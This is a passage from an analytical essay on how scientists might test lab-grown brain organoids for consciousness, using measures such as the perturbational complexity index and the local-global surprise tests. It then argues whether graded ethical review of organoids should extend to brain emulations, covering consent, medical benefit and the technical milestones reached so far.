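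Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* points out that organoids would fail the clinical test for consciousness, since they can't blink or recoil from something painful. Failing it proves little, because some people fail it while conscious. According to Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), researchers at Columbia University played tones to 41 intensive care patients who didn't respond to their doctors. The researchers asked the patients to speed up the tones by trying to open and close their right hand, and to slow them down by not trying. A computer adjusted the tones using signals from scalp electrodes, and 13 patients managed to control them. Four of those 13 regained consciousness before leaving hospital, compared with one of the other 28.

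This is good evidence of hidden awareness because the patients had to understand an instruction and try to follow it. An organoid can't do either, so a test for organoids can't rely on instructions or movement.

### The perturbational complexity index

The best-known test of this kind is the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. It measures how complicated the brain's response is to a single pulse:

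1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads over the next few hundred milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the results, which removes most of the activity that the pulse didn't cause.
3. They turn the response into a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the activity there was clearly above its normal level, and 0 if it wasn't.
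4. An algorithm much like the one that shrinks a zip file counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. The researchers divide this count by roughly what a random grid with the same proportion of 1s would need.

The formula is PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H), where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of cells in the grid, and H measures how evenly the cells divide between 0s and 1s. PCI usually falls between 0 and 1.

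In dreamless sleep, the pulse tends to cause either a small local response or one large wave that looks the same everywhere. Both are repetitive, so they compress well and the score is low. In someone who is awake, different regions respond differently and keep affecting one another, so the grid is harder to compress. Random noise is also hard to compress, so the researchers average many responses first.

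Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and colleagues calibrated the index in 2016 on 150 people who could say what they had experienced, either at the time or after waking. Some were awake, some were dreaming, and others were in dreamless sleep or under anaesthetic. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers then tested 38 patients who showed minimal but definite signs of consciousness, and 36 scored above the cut-off. Nine of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state also scored above it. The index alone can't show whether those nine were conscious or were false positives.

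### Applying the index to a dish

Massimini and the philosopher Andrea Lavazza suggested in 2018 that scientists could adapt the index for organoids, because it doesn't require senses or muscles. Electrodes under the organoid can deliver the pulse and record the response, and the same algorithm can compress the grid.

The cut-off is much harder to transfer to organoids, because the score depends on the number of electrodes, their spacing and the strength of the pulse. Each electrode on a scalp picks up activity from a large area of cortex, while electrodes in a dish may be a fraction of a millimetre apart. An organoid and a person who both scored 0.35 wouldn't necessarily have anything else in common.

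More fundamentally, everyone in the calibration group had a brain capable of consciousness, and the index showed whether they were conscious at that moment. For an organoid, the question is whether it has the capacity at all. The researchers could also check the human scores against what people reported, which is impossible with an organoid.

In 2021, Ilaria Colombi, Massimini and two colleagues tried an adapted version of the index on flat cultures of cortical neurons. These cultures normally fire in slow, synchronised bursts that resemble deep sleep. When the researchers added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's arousal chemicals, the spontaneous activity became much more complex, but the index rose only moderately. It rises clearly when slices of cortex receive similar treatment and when intact brains wake. The researchers suspected that the cultures lacked the right circuits,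 such as feedback loops.

This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the index doesn't rise just because the neurons are more active. It doesn't help us interpret a high score from an assembloid that does have feedback loops.

Simpler measures are less promising. The review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* claims that synchrony, rhythms and entropy in an organoid's activity provide "quantifiable metrics for proto-conscious states". That seems far too strong, because neurons are highly synchronised during many seizures in which people lose consciousness, and random firing has high entropy.

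### The comparison with preterm infants

Other researchers have compared organoids with people at an early stage of development. In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues grew cortical organoids for about ten months and recorded their electrical activity. The organoids began to produce regular bursts separated by quiet periods, as the brains of preterm infants do.

The team then trained a machine-learning model on recordings from preterm infants aged roughly 24 to 38 weeks after conception. The model learned to estimate an infant's age from features such as the timing of the bursts. When the researchers gave it recordings from organoids, it could also predict how long the organoids had been growing. In *‘Consciousnessoids’*, Lavazza writes that the software found no significant differences between the infant and organoid recordings.

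The result is interesting, but Lavazza's description overstates it. A model that estimates children's ages from their height might also rank saplings by age fairly well, since both get taller. The organoid result shows that a few features change over time in a similar way, but not that the recordings match in other respects. The model could only use features that appear in both kinds of recording, and an infant's skull blurs the signal before it reaches the electrodes, so much of the infant's brain activity never entered the comparison.

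Similar bursts could also have different causes. A preterm infant's cortex receives signals from the thalamus, the eyes and the skin, and the organoids had none of these inputs. Lavazza accepts that the organoids needn't share whatever experiences preterm infants have. Some researchers don't even consider a preterm infant's brain activity complex enough for consciousness, according to Scientific American. An organoid whose activity perfectly matched a preterm infant's might therefore still not be conscious.

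The comparison is more useful as a measure of maturity. Koplin and Savulescu wanted measures of brain activity to replace their 20-week line, and this is roughly such a measure. A regulator could reasonably ask for closer review of an organoid whose activity resembles that of a 30-week preterm infant, as long as nobody claims that the organoid has an infant's mind.

### The neurons that played Pong

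Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs made a much bolder claim in 2022, when they wrote that the neurons in DishBrain, a culture that learned to play Pong, displayed "sentience". When Undark (2025) asked the philosopher Matthew Owen which studies had made people wonder whether organoids might become conscious, he named this one first.

Electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on where the ball was, and the neurons' activity in certain areas moved the paddle up or down. The neurons received a predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and a burst of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The researchers expected the network to change in ways that made its input more predictable, which would mean missing less often. The rallies got longer within about five minutes, but they didn't improve in the same way when the researchers withheld the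 feedback.

That is decent evidence of learning, at least in a modest sense. The dispute was mostly about the word "sentience", which Kagan's team defined as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A bacterium that adjusts its swimming to the food around it would arguably meet that definition. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists objected that the experiment didn't justify talk of sentience or intelligence. In reply, Kagan's team defended their definition and called for clearer shared terms.

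The critics were right to object to the word "sentience". Most people associate it with pleasure or pain, and the experiment tested for neither. The unpredictable stimulation changed how the neurons behaved, but that doesn't show they disliked it. A regulator who used Kagan's definition would have to protect many things that nobody thinks can suffer.

Even the performance of such systems can be misleading, because some of it comes from the equipment. The system in the Braille experiment reached 83% accuracy, but IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* reports that the decoding program reached 82% working directly on the stimulation data, with no organoid involved. The organoids had also received no training or feedback. They did help when the researchers added noise to the signal, according to *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key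 step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), but the 83% figure is very weak evidence of what the tissue can do. Any task-based test should include a run without the tissue.

### Eight tests for surprise

The most systematic proposal so far comes from the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni, who attended the Asilomar meeting, and Stanislas Dehaene. They published it in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni doesn't believe current organoids are conscious, but she thinks future ones could be and wants scientists to work out now how to test them.

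5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?* explains the idea with syllables. When someone keeps hearing "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu", the "bu" stands out at first, but after a few repetitions they expect it. If the next sequence is "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", the last syllable surprises them even though it matches the four before it. They can only be surprised by it if they have learned the whole pattern.

The local-global test measures how the brain responds to two kinds of change in a series of sounds. In people, a sound that differs from the one just before it causes a rapid electrical response. A break in the longer pattern causes a later response, after about 300 milliseconds. Dehaene and colleagues reported in 2009 that the early response persists when people aren't paying attention, while the late one appears only in those who notice the pattern. This fits Dehaene's favoured theory, the global neuronal workspace, which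 holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many regions at once.

Melloni and Dehaene would use electrical pulses instead of sounds. A researcher would send the organoid the same sequence repeatedly, then change it and record the response. Their framework has eight tests of increasing difficulty. An organoid that showed the characteristic responses in several of them would deserve further investigation, but Melloni and Dehaene don't claim that passing would prove consciousness.

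#### Ruling out tired neurons

Neurons respond less to a pulse they have just received many times. If a researcher stimulates one spot repeatedly and then switches to another, the second spot may respond strongly and appear to show surprise only because its neurons have not been stimulated recently.

Researchers have a good control for telling whether neurons are responding to a broken pattern or only to a rare pulse. *Acetylcholine enhances deviance detection in Hodgkin-Huxley neuronal networks* used it on simulated neurons, with 200 pulses in each sequence. In one sequence, pulse A was the rare exception, with 40 As among 160 Bs. In another, A was just as rare but appeared among four other kinds of pulse, 40 of each, so there was no strong pattern for it to break. If A causes a bigger response in the first sequence than in the second, rarity alone can't explain the difference.

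Another way to check is to leave out a pulse. The experiment in *Predictive encoding of auditory sequences in the human prefrontal cortex* sometimes omitted the fifth tone of a sequence that people had learned to expect. Without a tone, fresh neurons have nothing to respond to, so any response has to come from the brain itself. 5-tv.ru reports that Melloni and Dehaene consider an organoid's response to a missing pulse particularly important.

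These controls can show that the tissue has learned a pattern, but not whether such learning has much to do with consciousness.

#### Passing without being conscious

Quite simple systems can learn patterns. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes experiments in which repeated electrical pulses left traces in cultured neurons that lasted, in one case, more than five hours. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* reports that a software model given the local-global test detected the harder kind of violation, where the surprising tone is the same as the ones before it. Few people would conclude that the model was conscious. Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported in 2015 that the brains of some comatose patients also responded to breaks in the longer pattern.

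Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on a large language model whose inner workings partly resemble the workspace. They proposed further tests but urged caution about comparing the model with a human mind, partly because it has no enduring memory of events and, like an organoid in a dish, no body.

The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* summarises a more general objection from a team led by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Many experiments compare brain activity when someone sees an image with activity when they don't. But whatever stops the person from seeing the image, such as flashing another one straight after it, usually makes the brain process it less well too. The difference between the two recordings may therefore reflect how well the brain processed the image rather than whether the person was conscious of it.

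If Lau's team is right, a response to a broken pattern is evidence of fairly sophisticated processing, but its link to experience is unproven even in people. The tests are still useful, because an organoid that passed all eight would be very different from anything in a laboratory today, and that alone would be a good reason to look at it more closely.

#### Being conscious without passing

The tests could also miss a conscious organoid. The electrodes might be in the wrong place, or the pulses too fast for immature neurons to follow. More importantly, the tests suit a theory on which consciousness requires widespread communication within the brain. On the midbrain theories that Birch takes seriously, an organoid with a working brainstem could feel something very basic without learning any sequence, so one of the most worrying organoids in the laboratory would fail every test.

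Owen and several colleagues compared what three theories of consciousness, including workspace theory and integrated information theory, imply for organoids. This seems better than choosing one theory, since a regulator could use markers from several. An organoid that meets one theory's criteria for concern shouldn't be exempt because it fails a test drawn from another.

### The case against organoid consciousness

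James Croxford and Tim Bayne argued in 2024 that most of this worry is misplaced. Their argument is about disembodied organoids, which have no sensory input and no way to act. They don't deny that some other kinds of organoid call for caution.

One argument against consciousness in isolated organoids is that the creatures we know to be conscious all have brains that developed while controlling a body, and consciousness seems to depend on that relationship. A second argument is that an experience is normally about something, such as a red apple or a sore foot. Activity in a person's brain can represent a foot because of its connections to the foot, but an isolated organoid has never been connected to anything outside it, so it is hard to say what its experience could be about.

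One reply is that a brain can represent things without any current input. People dream with their eyes shut and feel pain in limbs they have lost. In *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, the bioethicist Lomax Boyd argues that an organoid with the right internal architecture for representing pain wouldn't need an outside signal to feel it.

But dreamers and amputees have had bodies, and their brains developed with them. The same is true of a pig's brain that is kept functioning after slaughter. Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher at Harvard, told Scientific American that it is hard to imagine such a brain being "empty", because the animal's life had filled it with memories and experiences. Her reasoning counts against consciousness in organoids, which have had no such life.

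A stronger reply is that some wiring might form without experience. Genes guide much of the brain's early development, and Trujillo's organoids produced organised activity without any input. A newborn animal can presumably feel pain the first time something hurts it. If genes can build pain circuits without sensory input, an organoid might grow them too, although it would need to grow far more of the brain than any organoid has so far.

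Croxford and Bayne give a good reason to think that today's isolated organoids aren't conscious. Their argument is a weaker reason to exempt organoids permanently, because researchers keep adding what Croxford and Bayne say is missing. Organoids already respond to light and move muscles, and the Pong cultures received feedback on their actions. The argument also supports the Nuffield group's idea of looking more closely at projects that let an organoid interact with its surroundings.

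### Acting on a marker that proves nothing

A regulator can ask for a review without first proving that an organoid is conscious. People keep smoke alarms even though burnt toast sets them off, because checking the kitchen takes little effort. A marker of consciousness can be used in the same way, provided the regulator is honest about how often the marker will be wrong and about the consequences of each kind of mistake.

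Suppose laboratories grow 1,000 advanced organoids and 10 of them are sentient. These numbers are invented, and the real figure today is probably zero. The regulator can set the cut-off on some test low or high:

| Cut-off | Sentient organoids caught | Sentient organoids missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 99 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Only about one in 13 of the organoids flagged at the low cut-off is sentient, so a positive result does not prove sentience. The cut-off wrongly flags only 10% of the organoids that feel nothing, but these far outnumber the sentient ones.

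Using the low cut-off instead of the high one detects three more sentient organoids and adds 89 false alarms, or about 30 for each extra detection. If a flag means that a committee spends two hours on the project, those 30 false alarms take up about 60 hours of committee time, which seems well worth it to detect a sentient organoid. If a flag stops the project for six months, they lead to about 15 years of lost research, some of which might have helped patients. So, as with combined triggers, the low cut-off is better suited to reviews and the high one to pauses.

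Nobody knows the error rates of these tests. Researchers could estimate false positives by running a test on things that almost certainly feel nothing, such as flat cultures and simple software. They could also try it on awake and anaesthetised mice to see whether it detects consciousness in a small brain. But measuring how many sentient organoids it misses runs into McKeown's dilemma, because they would first need an organoid they knew to be sentient. A regulator should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to look more closely, and be much more cautious about concluding from a negative one that an organoid is not sentient.

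A marker also shouldn't determine how much protection an organoid gets. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues that it is a mistake to match degrees of consciousness to degrees of moral status and research protection. Her warning is especially relevant to tests that give a numerical score. These tests weren't designed to measure how much protection an organoid is owed, so one that scores 0.4 isn't owed twice as much as one that scores 0.2.

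If a positive result brings extra scrutiny, researchers have a reason not to test for consciousness, and companies have a stronger one. The regulator would therefore have to require testing for organoids above some easily checked limit, such as a certain age or number of joined regions. China's guidelines already require laboratories to monitor electrical activity, but monitoring helps only if someone has decided beforehand which results should lead to a review.

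## Whether an emulation is relevantly like an organoid

No test can yet show whether an organoid is conscious, so most proposals for overseeing organoids would have somebody look more closely as the tissue becomes more elaborate. Someone who wanted the same for brain emulation could argue from precedent:

1. Organoids and emulations may both become sentient by degrees.
2. In both cases, the evidence about sentience is uncertain.
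3. Graded review suits organoids for those two reasons.

It would follow that graded review suits emulations too.

Nobody seems to have defended this argument in detail, though a few people have compared the two technologies in passing. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, remarks that brain organoids raise similar issues. Greely's *Human Brain Surrogates Research* lists four substitutes for a living human brain, including organoids, and warns that they may deserve some protection if researchers make them "too good". The list doesn't include software, but the warning would apply at least as well to a human emulation.

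Birch told 80,000 Hours that outlawing brain emulation would be a mistake, and he compared it with organoid research. Both might replace experiments on clearly sentient animals, so he argued that it would be inconsistent to stop either just because it might create sentience. This is an argument against bans, but it doesn't settle how strict the review should be. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) also puts organoids and AI in one family of cases. For each, he would ask whether the system is a sentience candidate, a priority for further investigation, or neither.

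### Gradual growth and sudden arrival

An organoid matures over months, so a laboratory worried about sentience in the ninth month can stop in the sixth. An emulation copied from an adult brain skips this development. If a mouse emulation works at all, it contains, from the start of its first run, counterparts of the circuits that let an adult mouse feel pain. So although sentience may emerge gradually across the field as researchers move from worms to mice, it could appear all at once in a particular emulation.

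Emulations can still vary in accuracy. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the choices a modeller makes, such as how many compartments to divide each neuron into and how long to make each time step. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computation. A crude emulation might seem equivalent to a young organoid, and so to need only light review.

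A crude emulation of an adult brain doesn't seem relevantly like a young organoid. The organoid lacks structures that haven't formed yet, whereas the emulation may contain every region, working badly. When researchers mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual checks suggested that they had missed some connections. Linssen and Koene point out that similar gaps in a human emulation could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. But people with amnesia can still be in pain, so a laboratory can't assume that its early, faulty emulations feel less than the finished one.

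Review therefore has to come before the first run, which may happen earlier than outsiders expect. A map of a brain doesn't show everything about how its cells behave, so researchers may have to fit the missing values, usually by running the model, comparing the result with data from real animals, adjusting the values and running it again. A laboratory might run a whole mouse brain thousands of times before it has anything to publish. A committee should see the plan before the team starts fitting the complete model.

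Early review is practical because the team has to scan and reconstruct the brain first and knows from the start which animal it is copying. Birch's "run-ahead principle" also supports it. He thinks policymakers should consider where a technology is credibly heading as well as what it can do now, because policy moves slowly. A committee that reviews an organoid a month late has probably missed very little, but if it waits for an emulation's first results, the emulation may already have suffered the harm the committee was supposed to prevent.

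### What an emulation's behaviour can show

An organoid in a dish shows almost no behavior, and electrodes record from only some of its neurons. An emulation with a simulated body could walk, feed and flinch. Its operators could also record every variable in the model at every step, so the tests scientists have proposed for tissue would be much easier to run.

How strongly the behaviour counts as evidence of sentience depends on how the team produced it. In Strickland's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that when an animal behaves as if it were sentient, the best explanation is that it is. A mouse hasn't learned what humans find persuasive, but a large language model probably has, from its training data, so its behaviour is poor evidence.

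An emulation falls between the two. It doesn't need to learn from human conversation, but its builders may still optimise its behaviour. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely a model's behaviour matches the original's, and they expect builders to optimise for it. Suppose a team keeps adjusting a mouse emulation until it limps after a simulated injury, as a real mouse would. The limp is weak evidence of pain, because the team would have kept adjusting the emulation until it limped, whether or not it felt pain.

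An emulation's behaviour is better evidence when nobody fitted the emulation to produce it. Linssen and Koene want emulations to copy the brain's mechanisms as well as its outward behaviour, and they expect detailed mechanistic models to cope better with situations they were not adjusted for. A team could check this with a test that it had not used to fit the emulation, such as conditioned place avoidance, in which an animal avoids a chamber it used to prefer after something painful happens to it there. Birch describes a 2021 study in which octopuses did this after a single injection of acid. They also scraped at their skin, and a local anaesthetic stopped the scraping.

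If a mouse emulation fitted only to walking and feeding passed the same test, and a simulated anaesthetic changed the result, its builders would have good reason to think they had captured the mechanism behind the behaviour. They still wouldn't know whether the emulation felt pain. Reading every variable in the model wouldn't settle that question. The emulation's behaviour wouldn't settle it either, because people who believe software can be conscious and people who believe it can't would both expect a perfect copy of a mouse to behave like a mouse.

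### Could software be conscious at all?

Computational functionalists think an emulation is relevantly like an organoid, because they hold that whatever recreates a brain's computations also recreates its experiences. Chomanski quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument for taking this view seriously. Neuroscientists generally accept that the brain produces consciousness, and the brain's cells obey the laws of physics. Mathematics can represent physical systems as precisely as anyone likes, so a computer could in principle simulate the brain's activity. Bancroft concludes that we must consider the possibility that such a simulation is conscious.

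That modest conclusion seems right, but the argument can't support a stronger one. A computer can simulate a storm in great detail without anything getting wet. Functionalists can answer that a simulated calculator really adds. The disagreement is about whether simulating a brain would produce experience or only model it.

Functionalists also disagree about how much detail an emulation needs to be conscious. Birch takes seriously the view that the general type of computation, such as the global workspace in Dehaene's theory, might be enough. Others would require a match at every level, including processes inside individual neurons. A coarse emulation could be conscious only on the first view.

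Biological naturalists think that computers are made of the wrong material to be conscious. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, considers conscious AI unlikely on current paths, but more plausible as systems become more like brains or more like living things. Emulations are an awkward case for him because they are about as brain-like as software can be but have no metabolism. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, suggests that consciousness might depend on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation that left this out might behave correctly without being conscious.

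It is hard to say what living tissue is supposed to contribute to consciousness. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that it isn't always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. He divides biological naturalism into two versions and finds neither entirely compelling. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness don't settle whether AI could be conscious. He suggests one that would, which is that the laws of nature may allow only things with biological states to be conscious. If so, even a perfect human emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious.

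Everything we know to be conscious is alive, which is some evidence for the biological view, but it also has a brain that processes information in certain ways, so these examples fit functionalism equally well. It seems unreasonable to be certain of either view.

Organoids have living neurons but lack most of a brain's organisation, while an emulation would have the organisation without the neurons. Adding missing regions to an organoid therefore removes some of the reasons for doubting that it is sentient, but moving from emulating flies to emulating mice removes none of the doubt about whether software can be sentient.

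Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that software of this kind can be sentient, a 95% chance that real mice are sentient, and a 5% chance that real worms are. If both emulations are accurate, the mouse emulation has a 19% chance of being sentient (0.2 × 0.95) and the worm emulation has a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05). The doubt about software reduces both figures by the same proportion, so it is no reason to review the two emulations equally. A 19% chance is also too high to ignore. Birch reaches a similar position without numbers. He thinks sentience is more probable in an animal than in its emulation, but still regards the emulation as a potential sentience candidate.

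### Why the exemption doesn't carry over

Graded review may suit organoids, but the ISSCR exempts them, so someone could cite the same precedent for leaving emulations alone.

Whether that would work depends on why people think organoids can be exempt. *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, a paper from March 2026, says that many neuroscience articles dismiss organoid consciousness, much as Croxford and Bayne do, because organoids have no body, senses or surroundings to interact with. The paper calls these arguments too simplistic, but it also compares organoids with surgically removed brain tissue. People generally regard that tissue as non-conscious and without moral status, even though it can be larger and more mature than an organoid and may have helped form memories.

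An accurate emulation of a whole mouse brain in a simulated body would be very different from an organoid. It would have the mouse's circuits, receive sensory signals and move a body through surroundings that respond. Comparing it to removed tissue wouldn't justify an exemption, because it would reproduce the whole brain. The emulation would have working versions of everything that organoids are supposed to be exempt for lacking. If function is what matters, the reasoning that exempts organoids therefore counts against exempting the emulation.

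Some people already judge organoids by function. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* adopts Henry Shevlin's idea that an unfamiliar entity can gain moral status by being cognitively equivalent to a more familiar one, such as a human or a great ape. The idea covers robots and AI as well as organoids, so it would cover emulations too.

A regulator could instead say that function isn't what matters, and that an emulation has only numbers where a mouse has circuits. This is consistent, but skipping review on that basis would require near certainty that the biological view is true, and the arguments for it aren't good enough to justify that. The regulator would also lose an easy reason for exempting organoids, which already have living tissue and are steadily acquiring the other features of a brain.

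The answer is less clear for partial emulations. A simulated piece of cortex with no inputs is much like removed tissue, and could reasonably share its exemption. A whole brain running without a body is harder to classify. It would lack senses, as an organoid does, but its wiring would come from an animal that had used them. It might also suffer from being cut off from sensory input, so leaving out the body isn't obviously the safe option.

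Even if emulations need oversight, a committee may not provide it well. Chomanski points out that some researchers strongly criticize the boards that review human-subjects research, and that others have found no good way to measure how well the boards work. He expects licensing bodies to have similar problems, because interest groups could capture them. He would rather let human-like emulations earn money and hire protection agencies, which would compete for their business.

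Chomanski's doubts about boards are fair, but the lack of evidence that they work doesn't show that they fail. His alternative also needs customers who can complain and change provider. He accepts that animal emulations couldn't do this, and suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Lawsuits might deter some abuse, but people can only sue after the suffering has happened. The first emulations will probably be of animals, so a committee that reviews the plan beforehand seems the better place to start.

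Thomas Metzinger, another philosopher, wants a moratorium on research that "knowingly risks" creating artificial sentience. Birch objects that very few AI researchers believe they are about to create it, so a ban that depended on their beliefs would cover very little. This objection is weaker for emulation. Researchers who set out to copy an entire mouse brain know that the original could suffer, so they could not easily claim to be unaware that the copy might too.

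### Sandberg's principle of assuming the most

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a way to act without first settling whether software can be conscious. The principle, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that people should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it correspondingly. A laboratory would give a mouse emulation the consideration it owes a mouse. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, says that an experiment too painful for the animal may also be too painful for the emulation.

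The advantage of this principle is that a regulator could apply it before the first run, because it depends on the species and not on a test. Protection would also increase from fly to mouse to human without anyone having to measure complexity. *Organoid Ethical Typology* similarly recommends treating potentially sentient organoids on a par with laboratory animals. But an organoid isn't a copy of any animal's brain, so someone still has to decide which animal to compare it with.

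One objection is that the principle treats a possibility as a fact. Suppose a laboratory can run a painful experiment on either a mouse or its emulation. Under strict parity, it would have no reason to prefer the emulation, even though the mouse can certainly suffer and the emulation might not. That would be a bad result, since sparing animals is one of the main reasons to want emulations. A regulator could keep parity as the default for treating emulations and still prefer using an emulation when the only alternative is a live animal.

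Following the principle could also be very expensive. Sandberg himself considers human emulations that develop something like a mental illness. If it would be wrong to let a human patient die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories might then have to look after many emulations with no realistic prospect of curing them. This seems more like a reason not to attempt a human emulation until failures are rare than a reason to reject the principle, though some would reject it.

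Despite its name, the principle doesn't assume the worst. A faulty emulation might suffer more than the original did, for example if an error left its pain circuits permanently active. Birch also raises the possibility that an artificial system could be sentient in a form we can't understand, with different needs from ours. A laboratory that gave its emulation what a mouse needs could miss both problems. Monitoring the emulation's internal state would help more with the first problem than with the second.

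Treating an emulation like the original animal protects it only as well as the law protects the animal. Chomanski notes that the main American animal welfare law excludes rats and mice, the species that researchers use most, so an emulated mouse treated the same way would be excluded too. Sandberg's principle is a good starting assumption about what an emulation might feel, but a regulator would still have to decide what protection it should get.

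### Human origin and consent

Some people are uneasy about neural organoids simply because they come from human cells. An organoid carries the donor's genome but none of their memories, while a human emulation would copy the memories without containing any human cells. If the main concern is suffering, human origin isn't a good guide for either technology, because a mouse emulation could be much more likely to suffer than a human organoid.

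Human origin matters for consent. An organoid donor agrees to what happens to some cells, and almost nobody thinks the organoid is the donor. Linssen and Koene assume that an emulation would preserve the identity of the person whose brain it copied, and might have a claim to human rights. If they are right, the donor is also the research subject and can decide beforehand what to accept. Chomanski adds that the donor could arrange her own protection before the procedure.

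If they are wrong, the emulation is a new person who never agreed to anything. Anyone with access to the hardware could alter or delete it. Chomanski compares this dependence to a very small child's, except that it might last for the emulation's whole life, even if it has an adult mind. The donor's consent wouldn't make this acceptable, just as a parent's consent wouldn't justify keeping an adult son under someone's complete control.

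Withdrawing consent is harder too. De Jongh and colleagues report that ethicists have asked whether donors could still withdraw if their organoids became conscious. For a working human emulation, honouring the donor's withdrawal might mean ending a life that the emulation wants to continue. Unlike an organoid, an emulation that could talk could be asked what it wants. Its answer should count, but *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) warns that it would be far too easy to dismiss a human emulation as non-human and experiment on it anyway. The paper recommends using insect emulations as an early opportunity to write ethical guidelines.

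Emulation researchers may also want different donors from organoid researchers. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first people emulated have no brain injury or mental disorder. Organoid researchers often look for donors who have the disorder they want to study, because those donors' cells carry its genetic causes.

### Medical benefit

Organoid research is already producing possible treatments, such as the Timothy syndrome drug, while the medical case for emulation is mostly a prediction. Birch thinks a working brain emulation would have immense scientific value because researchers could make very precise changes to it instead of injuring a living brain. He would like to see more of this work, but expects an emulated mouse to be a long way off.

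An emulation would also need the right kind of detail to help patients. Linssen and Koene describe levels of modelling from individual molecules to whole populations of neurons. An emulation that represented only the firing of neurons might reproduce a mouse's behaviour and still be useless for testing a drug that acts on chemistry inside the cell. Adding the chemistry would make it more useful, but would also remove one of the reasons for doubting that it was conscious. Greely describes the same problem with organoids, where the models that would help patients most are also the ones most likely to need protection.

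At present, though, a six-month pause in organoid research could hold up a treatment for people who are already ill, while the same pause before the first run of a mouse emulation would probably do patients very little harm. A regulator can therefore reasonably require advance approval for the emulation while asking much less of most organoid laboratories. That could change once emulations are good enough to replace large numbers of animal experiments, because a delay would then mean more suffering for animals that are certainly sentient.

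## Fitting levels of review to emulation milestones

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out technical milestones towards copying a human brain, following a two-day workshop in Oxford. According to the Alignment Forum's *Brain emulation roadmap*, the experts there discussed feasibility and milestones but avoided philosophical issues and the effects on society. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out ethics and consciousness. Anyone matching levels of review to milestones therefore has to start from an engineering account of what exists.

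Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in not counting a model as an emulation just because its outputs match a brain's. For example, a chatbot trained on someone's diary would only simulate the writer. If a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the chatbot would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory if the writer did and lack it otherwise.

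### What researchers have built so far

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What the best models reproduce | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | Over half the neurons, and slow chemical signals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Holding position in moving water, control of eye position | A finished map, and models of more than one circuit |
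| Adult fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits | Learning, background activity, most chemical signals |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Resting activity in a generic cortex | A map of any whole brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Networks of roughly the right size | Nearly everything specific to a person |

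Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986 but still haven't emulated a worm. The most complete attempt, BAAIWorm, links 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles and feeds input from the body's surroundings back to the neurons. No worm model includes neuropeptides, chemical signals that worms rely on heavily. When researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded the others, the signals often took routes they wouldn't have expected from the wiring. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the test bed for a first attempt to build a whole-brain model from the molecules up, so researchers seem not to have reached even the smallest milestone.

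Fly emulation is further along in some ways. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the map of a whole adult fly brain, with about 50 million synapses. Троицкий вариант's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains how little of the model comes from measurement. The map shows only which neurons connect and at how many points. A separate program predicts from the images which chemical each synapse uses, and the model gives every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each neuron's threshold.

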